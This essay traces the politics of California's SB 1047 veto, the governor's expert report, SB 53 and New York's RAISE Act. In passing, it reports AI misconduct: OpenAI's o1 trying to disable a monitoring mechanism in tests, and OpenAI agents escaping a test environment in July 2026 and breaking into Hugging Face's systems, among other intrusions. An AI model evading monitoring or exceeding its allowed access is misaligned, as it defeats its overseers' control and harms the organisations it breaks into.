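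Elon Musk backed the bill even though he had once called Wiener an "utter scumbag". His support was useful to the bill's advocates because he ran an AI company that the bill would probably have covered, and because he was not known for supporting Democratic regulation.

On 9 September at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom in support of the bill, calling its requirements "feasible and appropriate". Three of the five companies had opposed the bill. The letter is fairly good evidence that developers could comply, because people who build these systems know what testing them involves, and the current employees had little to gain by publicly contradicting their employers.

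The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, as did two women's groups, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her. More than 125 people from the entertainment industry signed a letter to Newsom, including the actors Mark Hamill and Pedro Pascal and the producer Shonda Rhimes. The *Los Angeles Times* editorial board also supported the bill.

Some of these alliances predated the campaign. Hinton had already signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and the three sponsors had come together before the bill's details were worked out. The actors and the women's groups were new allies. Nathan Calvin told White and Korte that the dispute started as a fight within the technology industry and had become broader by the end.

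It is less clear how much the new allies cared about the bill itself. SAG-AFTRA's main concern was that studios would use AI to copy actors' faces and voices, and Newsom signed bills that September to give performers more control over such copies. Dean Ball wrote after the veto that some of the actors dismissed the risk of catastrophe and supported the bill because they disliked AI in general. He may be right about some of them, but the union referred to "inevitable catastrophes" in its statement on the veto. A coalition can also pass laws without its members agreeing on the reasons for them.

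Organised labour might have offered more help of this kind, though its quarrels with Newsom were about jobs. Lorena Gonzalez, the leader of the California Labor Federation, was already complaining that he was "enamored" with technology, and the Teamsters union was angry with him about driverless trucks.

### The polls

Both campaigns claimed public support and had polls to back the claim. The table lists the organisation behind each poll and summarises what interviewers told people about the bill.

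| Poll | What the question told people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce | A new state agency would determine how companies develop AI; small startups might pay tens of millions in fines; companies might leave | 28% for, 46% against |
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, late August | Developers would have to run safety tests and would be liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions | About 70% for |
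| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute with Dean Ball | Neutral wording, with arguments from both sides in random order | 62% for, 25% against |
| YouGov, for the Economic Security Project | Developers would have to test for dangers such as biological weapons and add reasonable safeguards | 78% for |
| David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety | Almost the same as YouGov's | 77% for |

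Support for the bill ranged from 28 to 78 per cent, depending on how the question described it. The Chamber's question was the most misleading, because small startups would have had no duties as developers. The two questions that found the most support weren't neutral either, since they described disasters the bill might prevent but left out its possible costs. YouGov interviewed registered voters across the United States and Binder interviewed Californians, yet their results differ by one point, which suggests that people were mostly reacting to the wording.

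The poll that the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute and Ball worded together deserves the most trust. The institute is a think tank that favours regulation and Ball was a critic of the bill, so each had a reason to catch the other's bias. The joint poll's figure was 62 per cent, close to the institute's July result of about 59. This casts some doubt on the rise in the institute's earlier polls, to 65 per cent in early August and 70 at the end of the month, and so on whether the campaign was winning people over.

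In the joint poll, 68 per cent of Democrats, 58 per cent of independents and 53 per cent of Republicans supported the bill, but only two Republicans in the Assembly voted for it.

Most people had barely heard of SB 1047, and respondents who learn about a bill from the interviewer have no firm opinion of it. The polls are decent evidence that Californians liked the idea of safety tests and liability for the largest developers, even after hearing the case against, but poor evidence that many would have noticed a veto or changed their vote because of one. Transformer cites polling in which voters said they would hold Newsom responsible if an AI catastrophe followed. That may be true, but it wouldn't have worried a politician much if he thought such a catastrophe was unlikely during his career.

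### What the veto message said

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected first to the bill's threshold, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether people used it in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

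Supporters found Newsom's reasoning hard to take seriously. An *Open Letter* from opponents had warned of a "chilling effect" on AI investment, and Newsom used the same phrase on 17 September at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). Twelve days later, he objected in his veto message that the bill left smaller models alone. Wiener summarized the message as saying the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

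Some supporters doubted that anyone sincerely held the first objection. But the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had raised it before the final votes, when they called the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow". Newsom's two complaints are also consistent if one thinks, as Ng did, that the law should regulate uses of AI. Under such a law, a small model that helps run a power grid would face strict rules, and a large one that drafts emails would face hardly any.

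This approach does little about the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent. A hospital or a bank will follow rules about how it uses AI, but somebody who wants to make a biological weapon will not, so the developer is the last law-abiding party who can do much to stop them. Newsom was also wrong about "basic functions". The bill's duties applied to a model as a whole, so developers would not have needed separate safeguards for each thing it could do.

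Newsom also rejected any solution that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". This phrase has no settled meaning. Presumably he wanted evidence about how quickly AI is improving and which dangers are likely to follow. Wiener replied that some of the leading minds in AI had helped to craft the bill and called the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". No preventive law could meet Newsom's standard if he meant evidence of actual catastrophes. He may instead have meant a review by experts, which was easy to arrange, and on the same day he announced a working group to help the state develop safeguards.

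The rest of the message was surprisingly favourable to the advocates. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and called for severe and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve or no role for California in addressing the national security implications. He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act.

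Those sentences contradict two of the main arguments on Newsom's own side. The House Democrats had called the risks hypothetical, and OpenAI, Lofgren and the business groups had said that the federal government should handle the matter. Newsom could have justified the veto with either argument. Instead, he wrote that the danger was real and that California might regulate it alone, so it would have been embarrassing for him to veto a second bill using either argument.

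### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom's veto message may not give his real reasons. His critics attributed the veto mainly to his donors and his hopes of becoming president. Some of the critics' explanations have much more evidence than others.

Newsom's sincere desire to protect the industry is well documented. He had been friendly with technology founders since his time as mayor of San Francisco, and in 2013 he published a book on how technology could improve government. At Dreamforce he said, "I want to maintain our dominance." In 2023 he vetoed a bill requiring a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, and he vetoed a second attempt the day before he rejected SB 1047. But he did not always side with the companies. In 2024 he signed a law against "addictive feeds" for children that their trade groups opposed, and in 2022 he signed a children's privacy law that one of those groups then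 challenged in court.

The Los Angeles Times names Conway among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his removal in the 2021 recall election. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist, according to Transformer. Opponents could therefore reach Newsom easily, but nobody has produced evidence that he vetoed the bill in return for money, and the donations came three years before the veto. Conway's investments don't explain much either, because he had stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

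Whether Newsom's national ambitions influenced the veto is mostly guesswork. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, told White and Korte that angering technology donors would scare anyone planning a presidential run. That is plausible, but it is the opinion of an ally of the losing side. KQED noted that Newsom's presidential hopes were presumably on hold then, because Kamala Harris was the Democratic candidate.

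Observers had a similar theory about Pelosi, who was close to Newsom. Wiener wanted her seat in Congress and might have had to run against her daughter for it, so many people assumed that Pelosi opposed the bill to deny him a victory. That motive is still a guess, and she had ordinary reasons to oppose a bill that many companies in her district disliked.

Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, told KQED that hardly anyone in Sacramento could predict what the bill would do to the industry, so a veto may have looked safer when so many people in the business called the bill dangerous. Newsom said in September that SB 1047 was one of those bills where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". He was partly joking, but the remark is the closest thing to direct testimony that lobbying mattered.

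The behavior of Newsom's office is also some evidence that the threshold was not his real objection. Wiener said that the governor's staff had not engaged with him while the bill was moving through the legislature. This is only Wiener's account, but Newsom did negotiate over other bills. In his message on the truck bill, he wrote that he had offered several amendments and that the bill's authors had not accepted them. He made no such claim about SB 1047, though he could have asked Wiener to change the threshold while there was still time.

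Newsom probably already leaned against the bill because he feared for the industry, and the people he heard from most probably strengthened that view. His beliefs and their influence both pointed to a veto, so the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. White and Korte called the veto one of his least surprising moves of the year, but traders on the prediction market Polymarket still thought he might sign the bill. Its chances there fell from 46 to 20 per cent on the day of his "chilling effect" remark.

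### First reactions, and where the stocks stood in October 2024

The bill's opponents thanked Newsom within hours of the veto. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, praised him for choosing growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline". Conway promised to work with him on a responsible framework for AI. Pelosi thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Her praise was at odds with Newsom's own complaint that the bill exempted small models.

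Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of powerful companies. He also said the bill's failure would be a win in the long run if it led to actual policy.

Newsom's willingness to regulate AI was uncertain but had not obviously fallen. He had promised to work with the legislature on it, and he would now find it harder to deny the risk. The advocates distrusted the promise because Li was to help lead the working group. Teri Olle, whose organisation had co-sponsored the bill, called it "ironic" to put outspoken opponents of the bill in charge of safeguards and doubted that anything meaningful would result. Li answered that it would be ironic to write safeguards without the experts who build AI.

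The advocates still had the support of the legislative majorities that had passed the bill. Members had until 30 November to override the veto but did not try, which is normal in California and is weak evidence of their views.

The allied organisations stayed involved after the veto. The three sponsors said in a joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), that supporters would keep working on AI safety legislation, and SAG-AFTRA made a similar promise. Olle told Pluribus News that it had been "a huge learning year for everyone". Public opinion was favourable, though the support was shallow.

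Anthropic continued to support the bill cautiously. Jack Clark, a co-founder, called the bill imperfect but "a promising first step" and said the company would look for a consensus the following year. OpenAI, Meta and Google had opposed the bill and won, so they had no immediate reason to offer the advocates anything.

The advocates' clearest loss was in Congress. Nine California Democrats, including Pelosi, had publicly opposed an AI safety bill, and politicians don't like to reverse themselves. One of the nine was the senior Democrat on a committee that would handle federal AI legislation. If Congress ever took up such legislation, the advocates would need support from some of them.

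The opponents had shown that they could use hired lobbyists, open letters, social media and personal access to the governor to stop a popular bill after it had passed both houses. Advocacy groups such as Alliance for the Future had joined them, but the super PAC network Leading the Future did not launch until August 2025. The opponents' next demand, for federal legislation, was already taking shape. Tony Samp, head of AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, told Roll Call to expect "a growing chorus of calls" for a federal law that would spare companies a patchwork of state rules.

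## The governor's expert report and SB 53

Newsom chose three people to lead the working group he had announced with his veto. Fei-Fei Li, who had argued against SB 1047 in *Fortune*, co-directed Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and Jennifer Tour Chayes was dean of UC Berkeley's college of computing. According to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Newsom wanted "an empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. He had used almost the same words in his veto message to describe what SB 1047 lacked.

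Advocates expected little from a group that one of the bill's best-known critics would help lead. The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and invited comments. It received more than 60, at least a quarter each from universities, business and civil society. The reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had supported SB 1047. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), came out on 17 June. It took no position on any bill, but much of it suited the advocates.

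The part of the report most useful to safety advocates was about what counts as evidence. Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for not being empirical enough, and opponents had called its dangers hypothetical. Bommasani and colleagues answered that sound policy can rest on modelling, historical comparison and scientific reasoning as well as on observed harm. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. After that, Newsom would have found it hard to reject another bill on the ground that no AI catastrophe had happened yet.

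The group also reviewed what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists in one comparison. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI's o1 had tried to switch off a mechanism for monitoring it in 5 per cent of one set of tests. The group did not think such behaviour in tests showed an immediate danger, but it wrote that the evidence of risk had grown even since its March draft.

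The group called its approach "trust but verify". It argued that the state should let developers design their own precautions, since they know their models best, but that developers should have to publish what they do and outsiders should be able to check it. The group drew this lesson partly from tobacco and oil companies, which had researched the harms of their products and hidden or played down the results. It said it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

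The group wanted more testing by outside evaluators, with legal protection for people who do it in good faith, because publication alone would not be enough. Fourteen large developers scored an average of 31 per cent in a 2024 index of how much they disclosed about reducing risks, and a developer cannot disclose a danger it has not noticed. The group suggested protecting whistleblowers even when the conduct they report breaks a company's safety policy but no law. It also wanted a system for reporting incidents, starting with a short list of tightly defined harms so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones. Officials could lengthen the list as they learned more.

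The group's advice on thresholds was less helpful to Wiener. It thought that training compute should serve at most as a first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look. It also cautioned against choosing whom to regulate by company size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and risky models. SB 53 still relied on training compute and company revenue.

The group said very little about liability, meaning who pays when a model causes harm. It mostly mentioned the subject in passing, for instance when suggesting that companies could reduce their exposure to lawsuits by showing that they follow good practice. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* also notes the gap. Liability was what the industry had fought hardest in 2024, so saying little about it made the report easier for everyone to accept. It also left anyone who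 wanted liability back in the next bill without the support of the governor's experts.

Transformer called it ironic that the recommendations mostly mirrored what Newsom had just vetoed. They did match SB 1047 on published safety plans, outside checks, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but the group did not propose the bill's ban on releasing dangerous models. With the report, Newsom could sign a new bill as the work of experts he had chosen, without admitting that he had been wrong to veto Wiener's.

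### SB 53 from introduction to signature

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 without waiting for the working group's report. The Secure AI Project had replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor, but the campaign kept some of the Action Fund's experience because Nathan Calvin, who had explained the August 2024 amendments for the fund, had moved to Encode.

At first SB 53 did little more than protect whistleblowers and set up CalCompute, the least controversial parts of SB 1047. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May. After the working group's final report, Wiener added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, and the Assembly's Judiciary Committee and Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approved the expanded bill 12 to 0 and 10 to 0. The privacy committee also added more of the group's recommendations, such as a duty for developers to state the level of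 capability at which they would treat a model as dangerous. It limited the bill to companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue to spare startups.

The companies fought more quietly than in 2024. They still complained about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, but Transformer reported hearing that they mostly did so in Wiener's office rather than in newspapers. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which had opposed SB 1047 to the end, moved to "oppose unless amended", a formal promise to drop their opposition if Wiener made the changes they listed.

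Their joint letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reproduced in its analysis of 11 September, cited the governor's experts against the bill. It fairly quoted the working group's warning about thresholds that depend on company size and argued that SB 53 should cover every developer of a dangerous model, regardless of size. But in its 2024 poll, the Chamber had told respondents that small startups might pay tens of millions in fines, and it was now objecting that the bill left small developers out. The letter also asked for 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and for a clear statement that a developer isn't responsible for models that others have substantially modified.

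OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom on 11 August to treat a developer as compliant with SB 53 if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Most frontier developers, though not Meta, had already signed the European code and so could have complied this way. The public would have lost access to some information, because the code does not require companies to publish their safety plans in full. Transformer reports that the policy researcher Miles Brundage suspected OpenAI's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

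SB 53 contains a much narrower version of Lehane's idea. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, may accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state rule, but only if the federal rule is at least as strict, and it cannot accept compliance with the European code.

The last big round of amendments went into print on 5 September, a week before the Assembly's final vote. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they were a response to opponents' concerns. Among other changes, the amendments:

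- removed the independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- took away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that had actually caused harm;
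- made developers' assessments of the models they use internally confidential.

Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, blames technology industry lobbying for the weakening. The whistleblower provisions were weakened particularly badly. According to the San Francisco Public Press's *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, the final wording protects only employees in critical safety roles and leaves out thousands of others, as well as freelancers, outside partners and board members.

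Wiener got surprisingly little in return for the September amendments, at least in public. The trade groups had already softened their position before the amendments and kept it afterwards, though they thanked him for "meaningful improvements". The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Nathan Calvin said of the opponents that "some of these folks are just never going to be happy".

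Anthropic (2025) formally endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amended text appeared. Its letter on SB 1047 had been cautious and was not a formal endorsement. The September amendments had simplified the disclosures and removed the Attorney General's power to change the law's scope. Despite the timing, Anthropic's statement suggests that these cuts were not why it endorsed the bill, since it hoped later rules would require more detail about safety tests and let regulators update the requirements.

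The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 29 to 8. The version the Senate had passed in May required very little of developers, so the eight No votes don't show that senators had turned against a proposal they once liked. Newsom signed the final bill on 29 September. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, mildly welcomed the new law, as described earlier.

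### The two bills compared

The table compares SB 53 as signed with the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above $10^{26}$ operations that cost over $100 million to train, and some fine-tuned models | Models above $10^{26}$ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Compute threshold kept, cost test replaced |
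| Harm threshold | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Damage threshold doubled |
| Duties before training | Secure the model and write a safety protocol | No separate duties; the safety framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased models | Weakened |
| Published safety plan | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Kept |
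| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No duty | Lost |
| Release | Banned if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | Allowed, with a published transparency report | Ban lost |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; the state could sue for damages | No new liability for harm | Lost |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None; developers must state how far they used outside evaluators | Lost |
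| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raised the risk of harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; mostly after actual harm | Weakened |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on serious safety risks | Weakened |
| CalCompute | A 14-member consortium to plan it | The same | Kept |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Yes | No | Lost |
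| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Maximum reduced |

SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's disclosure duties but dropped most of its duties to act. A large developer must explain how it assesses and addresses catastrophic risks, but the law sets no standard for either. It must follow its own safety framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the law provides "disclosure of intentions", while real safety would require demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

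A $1 million fine under SB 53 is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company that can face it, so it is unlikely to deter anyone. But SB 53, though the weaker law, lets the state act earlier. A large developer can break it by failing to publish or follow its safety framework, whereas the final SB 1047 mostly allowed penalties only after harm or an imminent threat.

SB 53 also imposes a few duties of its own. Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report cases where a model deceives them in a way that gets around their controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. Wiener's office called this the first such requirement in the world.

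As SB 1047 would have done, SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and to send monthly updates on what the company has done about them. Whistleblowers who win in court can recover their legal fees, according to the California Legislature.

Even without SB 1047's liability provisions, developers can still be sued under California's ordinary negligence law. Transformer points out that published safety frameworks could help a court decide what reasonable care means in AI development. A developer that ignored precautions all its competitors had publicly described would struggle to defend itself before a jury. But negligence law falls far short of what SB 1047 offered, because someone must be harmed before a suit can be brought.

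### Why SB 53 became law

The legislature passed both bills, so the main question is why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047. People have variously credited the alliances of 2024, his own experts' report, SB 53's weaker text and events since the veto.

The fight over SB 1047 had left Wiener with two sponsors, people who knew the arguments, and legal text to reuse. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists more than 50 supporters of SB 53, including the University of California and the California Federation of Labor Unions, whose leader complained in 2024 about Newsom's fondness for technology. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* also lists the Little Hoover Commission, an independent state body that studies how government works.

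This helps explain how SB 53 got through the committees so easily, but it does little to explain why Newsom signed it. He had vetoed SB 1047 despite its famous supporters, good polls and big majorities. If allies made the difference, a longer list would have had to sway him in 2025 after an already impressive one had failed in 2024. The best evidence that the events of 2024 had an influence is Anthropic's statement that its support for SB 53 followed from the lessons of SB 1047, but Anthropic had come round to SB 1047 too by the end.

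Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way of enacting the recommendations of Newsom's own expert working group. This was a sensible argument to make to a governor deciding whether to sign a bill, whether or not the recommendations actually motivated it. Newsom's signing statement is better evidence of the report's influence. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes him on California's role in shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". Three months earlier, the working group had written that California could offer a blueprint for "well-balanced policies beyond its borders". The similar wording suggests that his office drew on the report when writing the statement.

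Newsom signed SB 53 even though it did not follow the report closely. The working group wanted independent checks, but the September amendments removed the audits. It had also cautioned against judging developers by their size, but the bill used a revenue threshold. In Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Scott Singer, one of the report's two lead writers, welcomed the law as a blueprint for transparency measures. The report seems to have been valuable to Newsom mainly as a justification, and a partial match was enough for that.

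SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047. It dropped the provisions the industry had attacked most, including the ban on unsafe releases and the duty of reasonable care. It did not address Newsom's complaint about the threshold, so he probably cared more about the burden on developers.

Some critics of SB 1047 viewed SB 53 more favourably. Reason, a libertarian magazine, had attacked SB 1047 as driven by doomsday fears, but the think tank that publishes it, Reason Foundation, praised SB 53 in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* for choosing disclosure over technical requirements and approval before release. Dean Ball thought SB 53 did little about the average American's worries but could still be worth passing. Before the final votes, he thought Newsom was about 75 per cent likely to sign it. Anthropic also preferred SB 53's disclosure rules to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates"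 of the 2024 bill.

Wiener's later comments suggest that he saw Newsom as the obstacle to a stronger law. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), he predicts that third-party audits could come back under California's next governor. This was too pessimistic, since Newsom signed two bills on independent auditors in September 2026. But if Wiener believed in 2025 that audits would bring another veto, his concessions that September make much more sense. He would have been bargaining for Newsom's signature, so the trade groups' unchanged position wouldn't have mattered to him.

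By the time of SB 53, AI had become more capable, and most leading developers had committed to publishing safety plans or had signed the European code. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise what it and many competitors already did. A law that requires so little change from companies is easier to sign. However, Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety plans before the vote on SB 1047, so company practice had changed less than it might seem. Congress had still not passed a law, and Newsom had written in his veto message that a California-only approach might be justified without one.

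If general enthusiasm for regulating AI had carried SB 53, broad consumer protection bills on AI should have done better the same year. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI bills in the states that year. Only a dozen were about AI safety, and another 33 were broad consumer protection bills like the one Colorado had passed in 2024. Those 33 bills made little progress, and Colorado delayed its own law.

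The weaker text and the report probably mattered most in Newsom's decision to sign SB 53. The text left out most of what his friends in the industry had feared, and the report let him present his signature as the result of a careful process. The 2024 fight over SB 1047 contributed to both, but its main contribution was the report, which Newsom would have had no reason to commission if the legislature had not sent him that bill. The report was a benefit to the advocates, although it resulted from their defeat and they distrusted it when it was announced.

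Newsom never had to decide on the July version of SB 53, which followed the report more closely than the final bill did and still had audits and a $10 million penalty. If he had, it would have been easier to tell whether he signed the final bill because of the report or because the text was weaker.

### The law since January 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) says that only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaching the law's main duties, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Hirst and Hossain) reports that the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. In February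 Wiener said it was too soon to judge SB 53.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks on their websites and to release a transparency report with each new frontier model. Their incident reports and internal risk assessments go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. The office must give the legislature its first anonymised summary by 1 January 2027. Until then, the public can read what a company promised to do but cannot find out how often it has reported incidents.

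SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state decided that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

It is easy to see why from the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

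- someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Nobody was killed or injured in the break-in, and it caused far less than a billion dollars of damage, so only the deception part of the definition could apply. That part excludes evaluations that a developer designs to bring out deceptive behaviour, and KQED reports that OpenAI was running such an evaluation. The exclusion does not cover every safety test, but the state would also have needed to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

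SB 1047 would probably have required a report, because it also counted incidents that only raised the risk of harm, such as a model acting on its own. Wiener told Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article, that Newsom should have gone with the original bill. He has a good case on reporting, but it is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in, because its main safety assessment came before a model's release and these agents got loose during testing.

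Even within SB 53, the September 2025 amendments may have been decisive, because they limited some kinds of incident to those that had caused actual harm. The working group is partly responsible, since it had recommended starting with a narrow definition and emphasized that advice more in its final report than in its March draft. It had also suggested letting officials widen the definition as they learned more, but the legislature didn't give them that power.

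The same gap applied to other incidents. Mission Local mentions cases in which models from Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems, and one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The public learned about these cases from the companies or journalists. KQED asks how many similar incidents developers have chosen not to disclose, and California has no way to find out.

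Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Every year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. This procedure does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, the part of the law that failed in July, so Wiener or somebody else would have to pass another bill to change it.

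In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger protection against models getting around a developer's internal controls. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that the company had originally opposed SB 53. Better monitoring would help, but the state would still not learn the results unless the legislature also changed the reporting rules.

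OpenAI changed its position just after it had to explain publicly how its own agents broke into another company's computers, so it would be a stretch to credit the advocates' campaigning. SB 53 did give the company an existing law to ask to amend, which is a smaller step than asking for a new one.

Several people from the working group returned to the subject in *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026 and written by Ziosi, Singer, Cuéllar and others. The paper defends SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later laws. It also calls for California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen the system of outside evaluation. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, served on the advisory group. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the paper, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports.

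## State laws that followed in New York, Illinois and California

Leicht expected the defeat of SB 1047 to make lawmakers elsewhere wary of even a minimal AI safety bill. New York tested that prediction within six months, when two Democrats introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). Alex Bores introduced it in the State Assembly on 5 March 2025, and Andrew Gounardes introduced it in the Senate on 27 March. California's SB 53 did not yet cover safety plans or incident reports, so SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, was the obvious bill to copy.

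### New York's RAISE Act

Bores and Gounardes copied a good deal of it. The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) shares these features with SB 1047:

- thresholds of $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million in computing costs;
- the terms "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol";
- a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
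- an annual audit by an independent third party;
- a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, including those that only raise the risk of harm;
- whistleblower protection that extends to contractors and unpaid advisers.

New York's bill left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, customer checks for cloud providers and CalCompute. The maximum fines were 5 per cent of computing costs for a first violation and 15 per cent for later ones. These were half the rates in SB 1047, but New York would have based them on the combined cost of all a developer's frontier models. The bill was also stricter than SB 1047 because it would have let the Attorney General seek a penalty for any breach of the safety duties, even one that had caused no harm.

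New York's bill partly addressed Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small models. It covered models made by knowledge distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. According to Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* (2025), the bill "appears crafted to address specific criticisms" of SB 1047. But its duties fell only on developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models, so a startup that cheaply distilled someone else's model would have had no duties.

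Open States records amendments on 3 and 9 June and final passage on 12 June. The version the New York State Senate passed dropped the audit and the section on whistleblowers. It set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, the same as SB 1047's for a model at that bill's cost threshold. A developer would be liable for harm caused by someone else only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented the harm. This limit was a sensible response to open-source developers' worries in 2024 about what strangers would do with their models.

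The ban on unsafe releases survived. Twelve senators had joined Gounardes as sponsors by then, including the Republicans George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo.

According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York passed the audit requirement and then removed it during negotiations. But the bill's text shows that the requirement was removed before the legislature voted, so the governor can't be blamed for its removal.

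Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, was responsible for most of the later losses. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to change it afterwards through "chapter amendments". City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul opened the talks by proposing to replace the whole bill with nearly the exact wording of SB 53. She treated this as her best offer, the sponsors could not accept it, and the talks stalled for a while.

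Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The agreed amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces everything the legislature passed in June with a new article. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The three most important losses were the ban on releasing unsafe models, the test based on computing costs, and the higher maximum fines. The test would have covered developers with a lot of investment but little revenue, including some in China. The maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

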